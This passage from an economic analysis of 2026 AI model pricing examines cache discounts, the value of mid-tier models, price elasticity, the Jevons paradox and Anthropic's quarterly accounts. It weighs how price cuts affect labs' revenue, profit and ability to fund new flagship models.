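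| Steps | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.18 | $0.90 | 24% |
| 100 | $13.90 | $6.48 | 53% |
| 400 | $175.60 | $55.90 | 68% |

Woolf estimates that a 75% cut in the cache price lowers an agent's costs by 70% to 75%. By this arithmetic, only extremely long sessions save that much, and most agents shorten their conversations before then. But a saving of about half is plausible for ordinary programming work, and a buyer who looked only at the headline price would have missed it.

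Cutting the cache price also lets a lab direct the discount to customers who run agents all day. They have the largest bills and the most reason to test a rival. A customer who sends Fable one hard question at a time reads little from cache and pays almost what they paid in June.

### Are mid-tier models 90% as good?

Martindale (2026) says in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost. The cost ratio is about right for OpenAI, whose GPT-6.1 Sol has a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's list price. It overstates the savings at Anthropic, where Opus 5.5 costs 40% as much as Fable 5.1 by list price and 55% as much on the 100-step job.

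The "90%" is harder to interpret because a program that is nine tenths complete may not work at all. Suppose a flagship completes 80% of a company's tasks at $6 per attempt, and a mid-tier model completes 72%, or 90% as many, at $1 per attempt. With one attempt per task, the flagship costs $5 more and succeeds 8 percentage points more often. The extra cost is justified if a completed task is worth more than $5 / 0.08 = $62.50. A day of programming is worth far more than that, but a reply to a customer's email is worth less.

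The company could also try the cheaper model twice, which would raise the success rate to 92% if the attempts were independent. That would be better than the flagship's rate, at no more than a third of the cost. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the real gain would be much smaller. A cascade, in which the flagship gets only the tasks the mid-tier model fails, works better. The average task then costs $1 + 0.28 × $6 = $2.68, assuming the company can spot the failures for free. The flagship handles only 28% of the tasks but receives 63% of the spending, though its sales are 72% lower than when it did everything.

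The models still differ on hard tasks. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined coding and data analysis that closed models did best. The gap also varies by type of work, which a single percentage can hide. In Anthropic's results, the cheap Haiku 5.5 scored 89% as high as the mid-tier Sonnet 5.5 on a programming test, but only 56% as high on command-line work. A mid-tier model could likewise come close to a flagship on one type of work and fall far behind it on another.

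Buyers' spending suggests that many of them see a difference between closed and open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. The average token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Customers paid this premium even though they can easily change models on the service.

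PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that customers were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Some of those customers may have switched to another Claude model, which would cost Anthropic much less than losing them.

### What an 80% price cut does to revenue

A lab that cuts a price by 80% needs to sell five times as many tokens to keep its revenue level. How many it sells depends on the elasticity, *e*. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

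new revenue / old revenue = (new price / old price)^(1 − *e*).

An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves revenue unchanged. At 1.1, close to the estimate for competing hosts, volume rises 5.9-fold and revenue 17%. Profit also depends on processing costs, which rise with every extra token. The table assumes that processing a token costs a tenth of the old price, or half of the new price.

| Elasticity | Volume | Revenue | Profit before fixed costs |
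|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | −28% | −60% |
| 1.0 | 5.0 times | unchanged | −44% |
| 1.1 | 5.9 times | +17% | −35% |
| 1.3 | 8.1 times | +62% | −10% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | +124% | +24% |

The price cut raises the lab's profit only if the elasticity is above about 1.37. Even if the cost of processing halved at the same time, an elasticity of 1.1 would leave profit 2% lower. A lab can therefore report record use and rising revenue after a price cut that reduced its profit.

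The elasticity also depends on whether rivals cut their prices too. A lab that cuts its price alone attracts new usage and takes customers from its rivals. When OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices, neither takes many customers from the other, and revenue grows only if buyers use the models more. The estimate of 1.1 comes from hosts competing to sell the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market could well be lower. Each lab may have a good reason to cut its price even if the cuts leave all of them with less revenue.

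### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had made Britain burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Investors often cite this argument, known as the Jevons paradox, when AI prices fall. Mills describes it as the idea that consumption rises when technology makes a resource cheaper, which is true of almost any good. Total spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, and the labs' profits rise only if it is higher still.

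The banks' arguments in Mills's article differ in the same way. Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens were leading to more use and that overall AI spending was rising. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese competition to increase demand for computing. That would be good for Nvidia and the companies that rent out chips, but they earn money whether the chips run Claude or DeepSeek.

By the October edition of Vercel's monthly index, customers paid 43.3% as much per token as in April, and Woolf notes that total spending had kept growing. Spending was already growing before prices fell, which complicates reading this as the Jevons paradox. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026) reports that customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April, while their total spending rose 43%. In June the price was flat and spending grew 27%, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models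 surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Spending grew another 37% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

Multiplied together, these changes put July's spending at 2.5 times April's. The price per token was within a few per cent of April's, so lower prices can't have caused that growth. Better models and new customers are more likely explanations, and Woolf thinks spending rose because the models improved faster than they got cheaper. Most of the price fall came in August and September, so only data from later months can show how buyers respond to it.

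The price per token is also an average over everything customers buy. Suppose a firm spends $100 on Opus, then adds an equal number of tokens from a model that costs a tenth as much. Its spending rises to $110 and its average price falls by 45%, although neither model's price has changed. Vercel's *Which AI model should you pay for* attributes the changes in its August edition to customers using a different mix of models, not to changes in list prices. Some of the index's fall therefore reflects work moving to DeepSeek.

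Data from Ramp, a company payment card provider, point to weaker growth in AI spending. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price Ramp's customers pay for tokens had fallen 41% since March. *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (SaaStr, 2026) reports that the heaviest-spending 1% of firms spent $9,873 per employee on AI in July and $9,568 in September. These firms account for 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

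Other firms increased their spending. The top 10% went from $740 per employee in August to $813 in September, but the median firm spent less than $16. A heavy spender pays as much as 600 median firms of the same size, so new customers who spend little can't quickly replace the growth lost among heavy spenders.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the stall mainly to lower prices for top models. That explanation fits September better than August, when the heaviest spenders' bills fell 13%. OpenAI didn't cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol until 21 August, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol didn't come out until 22 September. The August fall may have more to do with firms choosing cheaper models, or with holidays. Ramp also warns that the figure is volatile because the group is so small.

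Buyers often describe the cuts as a chance to save money. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at the publication's conference said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping businesses rein in costs while getting as much or more from AI. A company that gets more work done for a smaller bill has a price elasticity of demand below 1, though that could change if it finds more tasks to automate.

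### What the labs' accounts show

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in November, when it updated the documents for its share sale. Revenue was slightly above the $16.8 billion figure it had earlier given investors. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and SaaStr. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and certain charitable charges.

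| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Increase on the quarter before | $6.84 billion | $5.40 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic said that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue grew by $1.44 billion less than it had in the second quarter, so this accounts for about two fifths of the slowdown. The figure excludes revenue lost when customers moved to a cheaper Claude model or left for a rival, and revenue gained from any extra use the price cuts brought in. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only nine days of the quarter, so most of the effect of its price will show up later.

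Mowshowitz suggests two other reasons for the slowdown: many users disliked the versions of Opus before 5.5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If so, Anthropic lost business because its models had fallen behind in quality, and Opus 5.5 could win some of it back even at a lower price.

The operating loss had little to do with prices. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Nolan also gives this computing as the main reason for the lower adjusted margin, but prices probably contributed to that too. If Anthropic had collected the missing $600 million at no extra cost, its adjusted margin would have been about 18%.

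OpenAI hasn't yet published accounts like these. Its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) turned out in October to be closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion widely reported earlier, according to Patience. He warns that the labs calculate this figure differently, so it is a poor basis for comparing them. It also excludes costs, so it can't show whether OpenAI's price cuts have reduced its profits.

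Even full accounts can't show what happened in the cheap tier, because it is too small. Haiku probably brings in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so its sales could double or disappear without noticeably changing the total. Subscriptions also hide price cuts. When Sol gets cheaper, someone who pays a fixed monthly fee for Codex can do more with it, but OpenAI's revenue from that person stays the same.

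Large customers can also outweigh all other factors. Patience cites a report that two customers accounted for around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Who pays for the next flagship?

Cheap models may have widened the market, in which case the labs are collecting small payments for work that nobody would have paid for at last year's prices, and some of those customers will later need a better model. Or competition may have forced the labs to pass on savings they would rather have kept as profit. Patience argues that open-weight models can force such price cuts without winning much of the market, because everybody else has to match their prices.

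The evidence so far leans towards the second account for the labs' profits, but not for the use of AI, since volume has grown a great deal. Ramp's heaviest spenders paid slightly less in September than in July, and lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue in one quarter. It is too early to be sure, because Jevons was describing decades of steam power, and a company may need months to build products around a cheaper model.

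A wider market would also strain the labs' computing capacity. If a lab cuts prices by 80% and its revenue holds steady, it is processing five times as many tokens. Unless it has become five times as efficient, it needs more chips to earn the same revenue, and it can't train a new flagship on chips that are being used to serve customers. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing is an example of how expensive a shortage can be.

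Margins on Opus and Sonnet matter far more than margins on Haiku. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before the company's figures were public, estimated from computing data that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers. A 20% price cut across all its models would reduce that share to 30% if costs didn't fall. PitchBook calculated that a share below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. Anthropic can therefore afford the price cut if Opus 5.5 really is cheaper to run than Opus 5, but otherwise a few more cuts like it would make investors doubt the business.

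Investors are the main source of money for now. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it has spent very little of what it raised. With those reserves, it could train its next model despite any plausible loss of revenue on Haiku, or even on Opus.

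Price cuts are a greater risk in the long term, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That averages $45 billion a year, or two thirds of what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they will be a heavy burden if price cuts stop that growth.

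PitchBook argued in July that the lowest prices were already below the cost of serving customers, with private lenders covering the difference. The running costs of open-weight models give no reason to think this is true of Luna, but a company can profit on every token and still lose money overall after paying for training. OpenAI has cut its mid-tier prices more deeply than Anthropic, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public only next year. Until OpenAI publishes full accounts, outsiders can't tell whether it earns enough at its lower prices to pay for the next flagship.
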